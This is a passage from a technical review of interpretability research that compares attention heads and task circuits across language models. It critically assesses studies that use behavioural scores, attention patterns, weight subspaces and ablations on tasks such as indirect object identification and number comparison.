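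A head's layer number isn't a reliable guide to its counterpart in another model, even though layers run in a fixed sequence. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for the head that attends most selectively to the previous token in each of several models. It was head 6.9 in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters and head 3.2 in Pythia-160M, although both models have 12 layers of 12 heads. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, it was head 5.2. Adjusting for depth doesn't align these heads, because they are about a half, a quarter and a fifth of the way through their models.

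A head may also have no counterpart in another model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds on stories that sometimes included a codeword for the model to recall later. All six models learned to recall it. Xu attributed the recall to four heads in the first layer of one model, and to four to six heads in the last three of the eight layers in each of the other five.

Researchers can match heads in four ways.

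| Match by | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural score | A definition of the function and inputs that test for it | Functions that nobody has defined, and whether a given task uses the head |
| Attention patterns | The same prompts, split into the same tokens | What the heads write |
| Weights | A common coordinate system, or a comparison that doesn't need one | Which of a head's possible functions it performs on real text |
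| Causal effect | A task that both models can perform | How the head produces its effect, and heads that act only as backups |

### Behavioural scores: the case of successor heads

Researchers define some head types, such as induction heads, by their behaviour and then look for them in many models. Successor heads, which Gould and colleagues described in 2023, are another example. When given an item in an ordered sequence, a successor head raises the logit of the next item, such as "2" after "1" or "May" after "April".

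Let $x_a$ be the model's representation of item $a$, and $w_b$ the vector it uses to calculate the logit of item $b$. The head increments $a$ correctly if

$$\arg\max_b \; w_b^\top W_O W_V\, x_a = \text{the item after } a$$

where $b$ ranges over the members of the sequence. A simple successor score is the share of items for which this holds. The calculation begins and ends with tokens, so researchers can compare the scores of models with different widths and numbers of layers.

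Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including members of the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families. They also found that these heads use similar features to increment in different architectures. These "mod-10" features represent a number's remainder after division by 10, so 3, 13 and 23 share one. Similar features are stronger evidence of a match than the score alone, because two heads could both turn "3" into "4" using unrelated representations.

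Scores with the same name can measure different things. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used behavioural scores for several head types, but used its own version of the successor score because Gould and colleagues' code was not public.

Many other scores measure only where a head attends. Xu classified heads by how strongly they attend to one of six targets: the previous token, the first token, the current token, an earlier copy of it, the token after that copy, or the few tokens just before the current one. The selectivity score is a ratio:

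$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{\text{average attention to each other token}}$$

Xu's formula divides by the attention each token would get if the head's attention were perfectly even. That would limit the score to about 255 on Xu's 256-token sequences, but the reported scores run into the tens of thousands, so they presumably use the head's real attention to the other tokens. The ratio exaggerates differences between nearly perfect heads. The best previous-token heads in the GPT-2-style model and Pythia-160M scored about 28,000 and 82,000, but with 256 tokens these scores correspond to roughly 99.1% and 99.7% of the head's attention.

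A head's class can also depend on where in the text researchers measure it. In the GPT-2-style model, seven of nine previous-token heads kept that label at all five positions that Xu tested. Some behavioural measures do agree closely between seeds. In Pythia-14M, for example, previous-token attention began to develop after about 1,000 training steps in every seed that *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examined.

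A score that tests only part of a definition can select the wrong heads. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) searched for successor heads by looking for heads that attend to the current token. The search covered Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The top candidates in OLMo and OLMoE did attend mostly to the current token, but Pythia's top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one.

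Xu then ablated the five best candidates in each model and measured accuracy at continuing sequences such as days and numbers. As a control, Xu ablated ten random sets of five other heads from the same layers.

| Model | Original accuracy | Points lost without the candidates | Average points lost without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | 38.1 | 21.0 |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | 80.5 | 57.5 |
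| OLMoE | 76.3% | 1.7 | 21.3 |

All five candidates in OLMo were in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads disrupts the model's basic processing of its input, so the loss in that model isn't decisive evidence. In OLMoE, the candidates mattered less than random heads. This doesn't show that OLMoE lacks successor heads, because the search didn't test whether the candidates promote the next item.

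### Attention patterns: matching heads across retrained models

Researchers can match heads by their attention patterns without a list of functions. If two models split a prompt into the same tokens, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of every attention matrix is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, so the matrices can be compared directly.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley et al., 2026) uses this to measure how consistently heads recur when a model is retrained from another seed. It calculates the stability of head $a$ in model $m$ as follows.

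1. Run prompt $p$ through $m$ and a retrained model $n$. Write the attention matrices of head $a$ and a candidate head $b$ from $n$ as long vectors, and take their cosine similarity:

$$s_{ab}(p) = \frac{\mathrm{vec}(A_a(p)) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(A_b(p))}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(A_a(p))\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(A_b(p))\rVert}$$

2. Average this over all prompts to get $\bar{s}_{ab}$.
3. Do the same for every head in the same layer of $n$, and keep the highest average:

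$$s_a^{(n)} = \max_b \bar{s}_{ab}$$

4. Average the best matches over all the other retrained models, where $N$ is the total number of models:

$$S_a = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m} s_a^{(n)}$$

If a head's best matches in three retrained models have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its stability is 0.7. Attention weights can't be negative, so stability lies between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained 1,210 models across 26 configurations. Twenty-four smaller configurations had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and used one of two optimizers. The researchers trained each of these from 50 seeds. The other two configurations were the size of GPT-2 small, and they trained each from five seeds. For the main comparisons, they used 100 varied prompts written by ChatGPT.

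Middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model with MLP blocks and 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the output. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. Deeper models had a larger difference between their most and least stable layers.

Some middle-layer heads might have had good matches in other layers. When Bali and colleagues searched every layer, similarities rose slightly, but the dip remained. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, though middle-layer heads more often matched a head in a neighbouring layer.

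They also ablated each head in turn to see whether the unstable heads mattered, and measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In deeper layers, unstable heads tended to be more important than stable heads in the same layer. This evidence is fairly weak, because the correlations within layers were small and noisy and each layer had at most 16 heads. Still, it is a reason not to compare only the heads that match best, since that may leave out important ones.

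Weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small during training, made heads more stable. Bali and colleagues compared the Adam optimizer with AdamW, a version that applies weight decay separately from the main update. AdamW increased stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the attention-only models, with almost no change in perplexity. The gains were small in 2- and 4-layer models with MLP blocks. One possible explanation is that weight growth causes instability, since layers with larger query weights were usually less stable. The correlations between query weight size and stability across layers were −0.51 and −0.82 in the two GPT-2-small configurations. The 2-layer models can't be used to test this idea, because a correlation from two layers is always 1 or −1.

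### What a high pattern similarity can hide

Two heads in one model can have the same best match in another. Suppose a layer has two previous-token heads in one model, but one previous-token head and one duplicate-token head in another. Both heads in the first model match the second model's previous-token head, so the first model's layer appears perfectly stable. Starting from the second model gives a lower score because its duplicate-token head has no good match. Bali and colleagues say their method avoids the need for Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing. The order of the heads doesn't affect their score, but the score can't show whether two layers contain the same set of heads.

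Taking the maximum also favours layers whose heads resemble one another, because almost any candidate in such a layer would be a good match. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers were more similar to others in their own layer, while middle-layer heads were more distinctive. If a head has a similarity of 0.95 with its best match and 0.93 with the other candidates, the match is weak evidence of which head is its counterpart. A middle-layer head with a similarity of 0.70 to its best match and 0.30 to the rest has a much clearer counterpart. Reporting the gap between the best match and the average candidate would help distinguish stability from redundancy.

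Attention to the first token, which many heads use as an attention sink, can inflate similarity further. Suppose two heads each give 0.8 of their attention to the first token and 0.2 to one other token, but choose different tokens. For that row of the attention matrix, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

If researchers excluded the first token, the similarity would be 0.

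First-token attention is common. Xu classified about 20% of the heads in the GPT-2-style model as first-token heads, and 43% to 78% of those in the three larger models. None of the models Xu tested had such heads in the first two layers. If that also holds for Bali and colleagues' models, first-token attention can't explain the near-perfect matches in their first layer, but it could partly explain why stability recovers in late layers. Bali and colleagues don't describe any correction for it. A researcher could remove the first column of each attention matrix, rescale the remaining weights in each row to sum to 1, and check whether the late-layer recovery persists. Rows with very little attention left would need to count less in the comparison, because rescaling would magnify their noise.

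The first row causes a smaller problem. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head has the same first row. A head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the previous token therefore have a similarity of 0.2 on a five-token text, but 0.02 on a 50-token text. Bali and colleagues found that similarity fell as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed the drop to more varied interactions between tokens. The shared first row would cause some drop even if the heads' behaviour didn't change.

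Attention patterns don't show what the heads write, even when they match perfectly. In GPT-2 small, name-mover head 9.9 and negative name-mover head 10.7 both attend to names, but 9.9 raises the logits of those names and 10.7 lowers them. The match also depends on the choice of prompts, since a head that acts only on ordered sequences might look like an ordinary first-token head on prompts that contain none. The reported instability could also overstate how much the models differ as a whole, since Bali and colleagues found the models' residual streams more similar than their heads, although they used a different measure for each.

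### Weights: the projection kernel and the need for common coordinates

Comparing heads by their weights avoids having to choose prompts. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures how much two heads' subspaces overlap, for example the subspace that an earlier head writes to and the subspace that a later head's queries read from.

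Let $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{S}'$ be two subspaces with $m$ dimensions each, and let the columns of $U$ and $U'$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span them. The projection kernel is

$$\mathrm{PK}(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{S}') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2$$

The principal angles $\theta_i$ come from pairing the closest directions in the two subspaces first, then the closest remaining directions perpendicular to those, and so on. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ means the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Two planes in three-dimensional space always share at least a line, so the first angle is 0° and contributes 1. If the planes meet at 60°, the second angle contributes 0.25, and the kernel is 1.25.

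In GPT-2 small, $m$ is 64 and the residual stream has 768 dimensions. The kernel ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones, and is about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ for two random subspaces.

An older measure, the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, multiplies the two heads' weight matrices and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the originals:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W', W) = \frac{\lVert W' W\rVert_F}{\lVert W'\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

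This measure gives more influence to directions in which the weights are large, whereas the projection kernel counts every direction in a subspace equally. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures had correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, however, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19, so the choice of measure largely determines which connections look strongest. The projection kernel's top connections included more of the heads in the IOI circuit, and one of these connections runs from inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name-mover head 9.6.

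Yamagiwa and colleagues also apply the kernel to BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B, but they compare heads only within each model. The kernel can't match heads between models directly, because each model has its own coordinates for the residual stream. A researcher can rotate a model's entire residual stream and adjust the weights to compensate without changing its outputs, though some normalisation layers restrict this. If two GPT-2 small models were identical except for a random rotation, a head and its exact counterpart would have a kernel value of about 5.3, the same as two random subspaces. The kernel is undefined for models whose residual streams have different widths.

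One way to avoid this problem is to match heads by their connections to other heads in the same model. A rotation moves every subspace in a model together, so it doesn't change the kernel between two heads in that model. Researchers could, for example, look in each model for heads whose keys read strongly from a previous-token head. Two heads with similar connections could still have different functions, so this would only narrow the search.

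The other way to match heads is to compare them through the vocabulary. Yamagiwa and colleagues list the tokens whose output vectors fall most strongly within the subspace a head writes to. Researchers could compare these lists across models with the same vocabulary. The lists would be less useful for early heads, which often write information for later heads instead of promoting particular tokens.

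### Causal effect on a task

A head that matches on all these measures may still contribute nothing to the task being compared. Xu selected heads in the three larger models by attention pattern, then ablated each group on IOI. Xu's name-mover candidates attend from the final position to the correct name, and the inhibition candidates attend to the repeated name. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

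| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Five name-mover candidates | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five inhibition candidates | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Matching by attention pattern would pair Pythia's name-mover candidates with OLMoE's, but only OLMoE lost accuracy when these heads were ablated. The evidence is weaker for OLMo because ablating random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average.

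Ablating one group of heads at a time can also hide redundancy. In Pythia, ablating the name-mover candidates alone improved accuracy, and ablating the inhibition candidates alone reduced it by 33 points. Ablating both groups together reduced it by 53 points and made the model favour the repeated name. A researcher who tested only the name-mover candidates would probably conclude that they have no part in the task.

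Two heads could also match on one measure of performance and differ on another. OLMoE's candidate inhibition heads seem irrelevant when judged by accuracy, but ablating them reduced the average logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. The heads therefore strengthened the model's preference for the correct name but usually didn't determine its answer.

The random heads used as a control have to come from the same layers as the candidates. In the experiment with six seeds, Xu identified four first-layer heads responsible for recalling codewords in one model, then ablated the same-numbered heads in another. Accuracy fell from 53% to 25%, about as far as when Xu ablated the second model's own late-layer heads. Xu concludes that the two models share the four first-layer heads, but the random heads ablated as a control in the second model came only from its last two layers. Ablating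 any four first-layer heads might have had the same effect, so the result isn't good evidence that the head numbers correspond.

First-token attention also complicates causal matching. In one of Xu's tasks, the prompt states where two people live and the model has to name the city of one of them. Xu selected the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the correct city. Ablating them in Pythia raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, so they had been interfering with the task. Four of the five were mainly first-token heads. When Xu excluded all first-token heads and selected five others, ablating those lowered accuracy by 16 points.

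The same exclusion failed in OLMo. All five of its original candidates were first-token heads, but ablating them lowered accuracy by 27 points, while ablating their replacements lowered it by only 1. Most heads in OLMo attend strongly to the first token, and some evidently have other functions. Xu therefore recommends ablating each candidate separately. In OLMo, this showed that three of the five helped, one interfered and one had almost no effect, although all five had met the same attention criterion.

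## Comparing one task's circuit across model sizes and families

Two models can contain the same types of head but rely on different types for the same task. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare the models' whole circuits. So far they have done this for only a few short tasks, mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Designing the comparison

Every model in the comparison has to be able to do the task, because a circuit extracted from a failing model reveals little about how to perform it. This rules out many comparisons between sizes. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. It chose the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the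 same as guessing among four letters. The 7-billion version reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, so it could probably identify some correct answers but not match them to letters. The smaller models therefore provided no working circuit to compare with the large model's.

In Chinchilla, 45 of the 5,200 heads and MLP blocks supplied 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the right letter. Some of these heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. They seem to find it by its place in the list, but this explanation held only partly when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters. The study showed that researchers could use patching on a model of this size. Xu cites it as finding that different models use different heads for the same task, but Lieberum and colleagues analysed the circuit in only one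 model.

Whether models are equally good at a task also depends on the metric. In Xu's IOI test, Pythia 1B ranked the correct name above every other token on 90.4% of prompts, while OLMoE did so on 58.6%. But both models ranked the correct name above the other name on more than 99% of prompts. OLMoE's errors came from function words and punctuation that outranked both names.

Model families also split text into tokens differently. Xu used only words that are single tokens in all three models' vocabularies, and left out years beginning with 19 because the tokenizers merge their digits. To compare the locations of heads in models of different depths, researchers can divide a head's layer number by the number of layers in its model. Layer 24 of 36 and layer 16 of 24 both have a relative depth of 0.67. Relative depth helps describe where a circuit lies, but it doesn't identify a head's counterpart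 in another model.

Researchers should select and ablate heads in the same way in every model, and compare the damage with that from ablating random sets of equally many heads in the same layers. They should draw these random sets separately for each model because the number of heads can differ. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B both have 16 layers, but Pythia has 8 heads per layer and OLMo has 16, so ablating five heads removes twice as large a share of Pythia's heads.

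### Circuits in Pythia across size and training

The most extensive comparison within one family is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, in which Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. They used four tasks: IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. They measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters and used EAP-IG to extract circuits from models with up to 2.8 billion. Each circuit was the smallest they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

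All the models except the smallest, which has 70 million parameters, ended training with about the same performance on each task. Larger models did not always learn faster. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter model.

The relevant heads appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and successor heads emerged at around the same time. Name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. This timing suggests that the heads caused the improvement, and path patching confirmed that the same types of head contributed to the tasks.

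Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that function late in training as head 11.0 gained it. Performance stayed roughly stable, so other heads must have compensated. A list of the heads at one checkpoint would therefore have been partly wrong for a later checkpoint.

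Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the IOI algorithm had changed along with the heads. They divided the circuit into three steps. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform the inhibition heads, inhibition heads steer the name movers, and name movers and copy-suppression heads affect the logits. For each step, they calculated how much of the total effect on a receiver $R$ came from the expected heads:

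$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads' input to } R}{\text{effect of ablating all earlier heads' input to } R}$$

Suppose $R$ is the set of name movers. If cutting off their input from the inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 1.5, and cutting off their input from all earlier heads lowers it by 2, the inhibition heads' share is 75%.

In every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the share of the effect that came from the chosen heads changed little after the circuit had formed. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The researchers chose the heads again at each checkpoint, keeping those that scored above 10% on a test of the expected function and whose ablation lowered the logit difference. The result therefore shows that some heads, though not necessarily the same ones, continued to fill each role. Other heads may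 also have contributed, since a share of 50% means that half of the effect came from elsewhere.

The circuits also differed between models. The larger models' circuits had duplicate-token heads, but Pythia-160M's did not. Copy-suppression heads have the same function in Pythia and GPT-2 small, but they help with IOI in Pythia and make the correct answer less likely in GPT-2 small. The input to the Pythia heads strongly predicts both names, and the heads mainly suppress the one that occurs more often, much like the copy-suppression head in the Chinese model CPM.

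Larger models had circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six Pythia models in this range, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than correlation is significant. These counts are also not adjusted for the size of the whole model, which grows from 54 heads and MLP blocks in Pythia-70M to 1,056 in Pythia-2.8B. In Makou and colleagues' copying task, the circuits of larger Pythia models generally contained a smaller fraction of the model's edges.

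Tigges and colleagues also found that the components in larger models' circuits changed less during training. Some of the change they measured may be noise from extracting the circuits, especially for IOI, where they used only 70 prompts. Head 4.6's loss of name-moving is better evidence of turnover because it comes from a direct measure of what the head does.

The study supports generalising the IOI algorithm from one Pythia model to another, but the researchers tested the algorithm only for IOI. All the models have nearly the same design and training data. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, might give less consistent results.

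### Four tasks in three models

Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE and found much less uniform results. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and the other two models were trained on another called DCLM. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of the 64 MLPs in each layer.

For each task, Xu chose sets of heads by their attention patterns and ablated one set at a time. The four tasks were IOI, greater-than, continuing a sequence, and naming the city where one of two people lives. The table gives the set whose removal lowered accuracy the most, with the change in percentage points.

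| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads, −82 | Inhibition candidates, −32 | Name-mover candidates, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | Heads attending to the start year, −0.6 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Sequences | Successor candidates, −38 | Successor candidates, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Home city | Heads attending to the city, excluding first-token heads, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

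All three models were almost always right on the greater-than task, but their circuits responded very differently to ablation. Removing five heads that attend to the last two digits of the start year lowered Pythia's accuracy by 69 points, while removing five random heads did not lower it. Removing the equivalent heads in OLMo barely affected its accuracy but reduced its preference for later years over earlier ones, from a logit difference of about 5 to about 3. OLMo may have enough other heads for the task that losing these five only makes its answers less certain.

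Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same main cause with a comparable effect. This seems too strong. Removing previous-token heads caused the largest loss in five of the twelve, and the losses on the home-city task look comparable, at 32 points for OLMo and 38 for OLMoE.

The evidence for the main IOI result also varies between models. Xu divides the loss from the chosen heads by the average loss from ten random sets, which gives a ratio of 34 for OLMoE's name-mover candidates and 4.8 for OLMo's inhibition candidates. But such a ratio becomes enormous whenever the random loss is close to zero, and here the random sets cost OLMoE only 0.5 points on average. An alternative is to use the standard deviation $s$ of the random results:

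$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{chosen}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{random}}}{s}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy. This gives −3.4 for OLMoE and −2.7 for OLMo, so the two results are about equally distinct from the random ones.

Xu reports no results from the ten random sets to compare with Pythia's 82-point loss. Other tasks provide a partial control. The same ablation had no effect on Pythia's greater-than accuracy and lowered its home-city accuracy by about 6 points, so it doesn't simply disable the model. It is less clear why the ablation lowers IOI accuracy so much. Previous-token heads normally supply information to induction heads, but ablating Pythia's induction heads lowered IOI accuracy by only 1 point. The set of induction heads ablated may have been incomplete, since Xu found in the companion study that three further heads contributed to Pythia's induction.

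### Five outcomes of an ablation

Xu sorts the results into five categories. The criteria compare the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers.

| Outcome | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest effect in the model, at least three times the random effect | Greater-than heads in Pythia, −69 |
| Secondary cause | Typically at least 10 points and three times the random effect, but another set matters more | IOI inhibition candidates in Pythia, −33 |
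| Correlate | Heads have the expected attention pattern but little or no causal effect | IOI name-mover candidates in Pythia, +7 |
| Interferer | Accuracy rises when the heads are removed, together or individually | Home-city candidates in Pythia, +37 |
| Null | Effect no more than about twice the random effect, or within one standard deviation of it | Successor candidates in OLMoE, −2 |

The only heads in the study that clearly interfered with the task were Pythia's five home-city candidates, most of which are first-token heads. Removing any one of them raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. They attended to the wrong city nearly as much as to the correct one, and Xu suggests that their usual output competed with the computation the task needed.

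Xu does not apply the criteria consistently. Xu lists OLMo's successor candidates as the main cause on sequences, although removing them did only 1.4 times as much damage as removing random heads. Removing OLMoE's previous-token heads raised IOI accuracy by 26 points, yet Xu classes this result as null. The ablation might have raised accuracy by lowering the logits of other tokens, which OLMoE often ranked above both names, without improving the model's ability to tell the names apart.

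Xu also proposes that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks, because these heads were the main cause on three of OLMoE's four tasks. On one of the three, greater-than, the previous-token and task-specific heads had similar effects. Removing the previous-token heads lowered the score more (6.0 points against 4.6), but there were eight of them and only five task-specific heads, and the task-specific heads had a slightly larger effect on the logit difference. Only the other two tasks are good evidence for the proposal, and on one of them OLMo, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, showed the same pattern.

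The study uses only one training run of each model. Xu found in an experiment with six small models that the heads responsible for a task can differ between seeds, so some of the differences between Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE could also arise between two Pythia models trained with different seeds. The study is also limited because it chooses heads by attention pattern, which doesn't show what the heads output.

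### Which 124-million-parameter model fails at IOI?

Xu reports that "GPT-2 small" cannot do IOI, since its accuracy was 13% and it preferred the correct name on only 57% of prompts. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, and with *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, which reports an accuracy of about 80%.

This is probably because Xu tested a different model. The only 124-million-parameter model in Xu's companion study has the GPT-2 design, but Xu lists it as trained with nanoGPT, a public training program, on FineWeb-10B, a sample of web text. If "10B" means 10 billion tokens, the model may not have trained for long enough. In Pythia, name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and the 160-million-parameter model learned IOI more slowly than the mid-sized ones.

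Small size alone does not prevent a model from solving the task. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a model with one layer and two attention heads that solved a symbolic version of IOI perfectly. Xu's claim that IOI becomes solvable only at about a billion parameters therefore shouldn't guide the choice of models to compare.

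### Number comparison in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper from a 2026 ACL student workshop, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" Each model answered at least 98% of them correctly. The researchers swapped the two numbers to make corrupted prompts, then patched each head's output at the final position to measure how much of the correct answer's advantage it restored.

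| Model | Strongest head | Relative depth | Effect of strongest head | Effect of second strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 15.4 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 25.8 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

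In the Qwen models, one or two heads at similar relative depths seemed to write the answer. The researchers looked at the two directions in which the residual stream varied most across prompts. Along these directions, prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" were mixed together before the strongest head's layer and separate after it. In Llama and Gemma, the prompts were already at least partly separate several layers before the strongest head, which suggests that this head passes on an answer that earlier components have computed.

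Bhardia and colleagues also argue that no head in Llama or Gemma stands out sharply. That fits Gemma, but Llama's strongest head had 2.6 times the effect of the next, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen models are also less alike than the paper suggests. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, path patching found an earlier head that clearly fed the strongest ones, with effects of 0.15 and 0.25. In the other two Qwen models, the largest effect of any connection was 0.06 or less.

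The timing of the answer is therefore the best evidence for a difference between families, but it has problems too. The two directions with the most variation may not include the answer even when the residual stream contains it, so Qwen may also compute the answer earlier than it seems to. Tokenization could explain part of Llama's result. The two numbers start six tokens apart in Qwen and Gemma but four apart in Llama, so Llama's tokenizer must split each number into fewer tokens. Gemma splits the numbers as Qwen does and still differs from it, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation. Llama and Gemma were also labelled as instruction-tuned and the Qwen models were not, so differences between them could come from training stage rather than family.

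### Retrieval heads and the tasks that depend on them

Retrieval heads attend to the part of a long text that contains the answer to a question and help copy that answer to the output. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, presented at ICML 2026, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues compared the effects of ablating these heads across tasks and models. They wrote eight tasks that require extracting a fact from a company's annual report, and tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they ranked each model's retrieval heads, ablated the highest-ranked ones, and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

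Each model has its own table of cross-task ablations, in which ablating the heads chosen for one task generally also harmed performance on the others. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for heads that help a model recognise the task from examples. In three Llama models, ablating the heads found on one sentiment dataset reduced accuracy to near zero on three other classification datasets. The effect was weaker in two Qwen models.

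The rows of Anand and colleagues' tables hardly matched across models. If a task's heads did a lot of damage in one model, that task's heads did not reliably do so in another. The $R^2$ between pairs of models, which is the share of the variation in one model's results that the other model's results predict, was only 0.02 to 0.15 after correction for the number of heads ablated. The columns matched better, with values of 0.18 to 0.59, so there was some overlap between models in which tasks were easy to damage.

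This agreement could arise without similar circuits. Long answers or hard-to-find facts could make a task fragile in every model. The activation patching is better evidence that the heads do the same job. Restoring their normal outputs recovered much of the lost probability of the right answer, while restoring the outputs of random heads or other heads from the same layers did not.

### Fine-tuned versions of one model

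Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so the head numbers still refer to the same units and researchers can compare circuits directly. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) compared how Llama-7B and fine-tuned versions of it track which object is in which box. Largely the same circuit performed the task in all the models. The fine-tuned models did better mainly because they were better at handling information about the correct object's position.

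*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compared copies of a Llama model fine-tuned on different datasets and reported that matching heads by number worked well. Heads' retrieval scores on a real task had a cosine similarity above 0.66 with their scores on most synthetic versions of that task, but the similarity was lower between different kinds of task. Fine-tuning therefore seems to preserve the roles of many heads. This makes instruction tuning a less likely explanation for the difference between Qwen and Llama on number comparison, although nobody has tested that task before and after tuning.

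### Transformers and Mamba

A comparison with a model that has no attention heads has to use other units. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter Mamba, which passes information between tokens through a running state and a short convolution over neighbouring tokens. The two models have the same tokenizer and training data. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of both models, then recorded when every feature was active across a million tokens. For each Pythia feature $i$, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most:

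$$\rho_i = \max_j \, \mathrm{corr}(v_i^{\text{Pythia}}, v_j^{\text{Mamba}})$$

where $v$ lists a feature's activity on every token. The average was 0.74. To see how much of the shortfall from 1 came from the architecture, they repeated the comparison with a second Pythia model trained from another seed, which gave 0.76, and with a second set of autoencoders for the same Pythia model, which gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the score by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did.

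The small gap may slightly overstate Mamba's similarity to Pythia. Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match, and the highest correlation tends to rise with the number of candidates. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Matching features tended to occur at the same relative depth in the two models.

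Similar features don't guarantee similar circuits, so Wang, Ge and colleagues also examined induction in Mamba. They found a circuit similar in structure to the one in transformers. However, Mamba often uses its convolution to store information about a token at the next token's position, a step that a previous-token head performs in a transformer's induction circuit.

### Do the disagreements come from the models or the methods?

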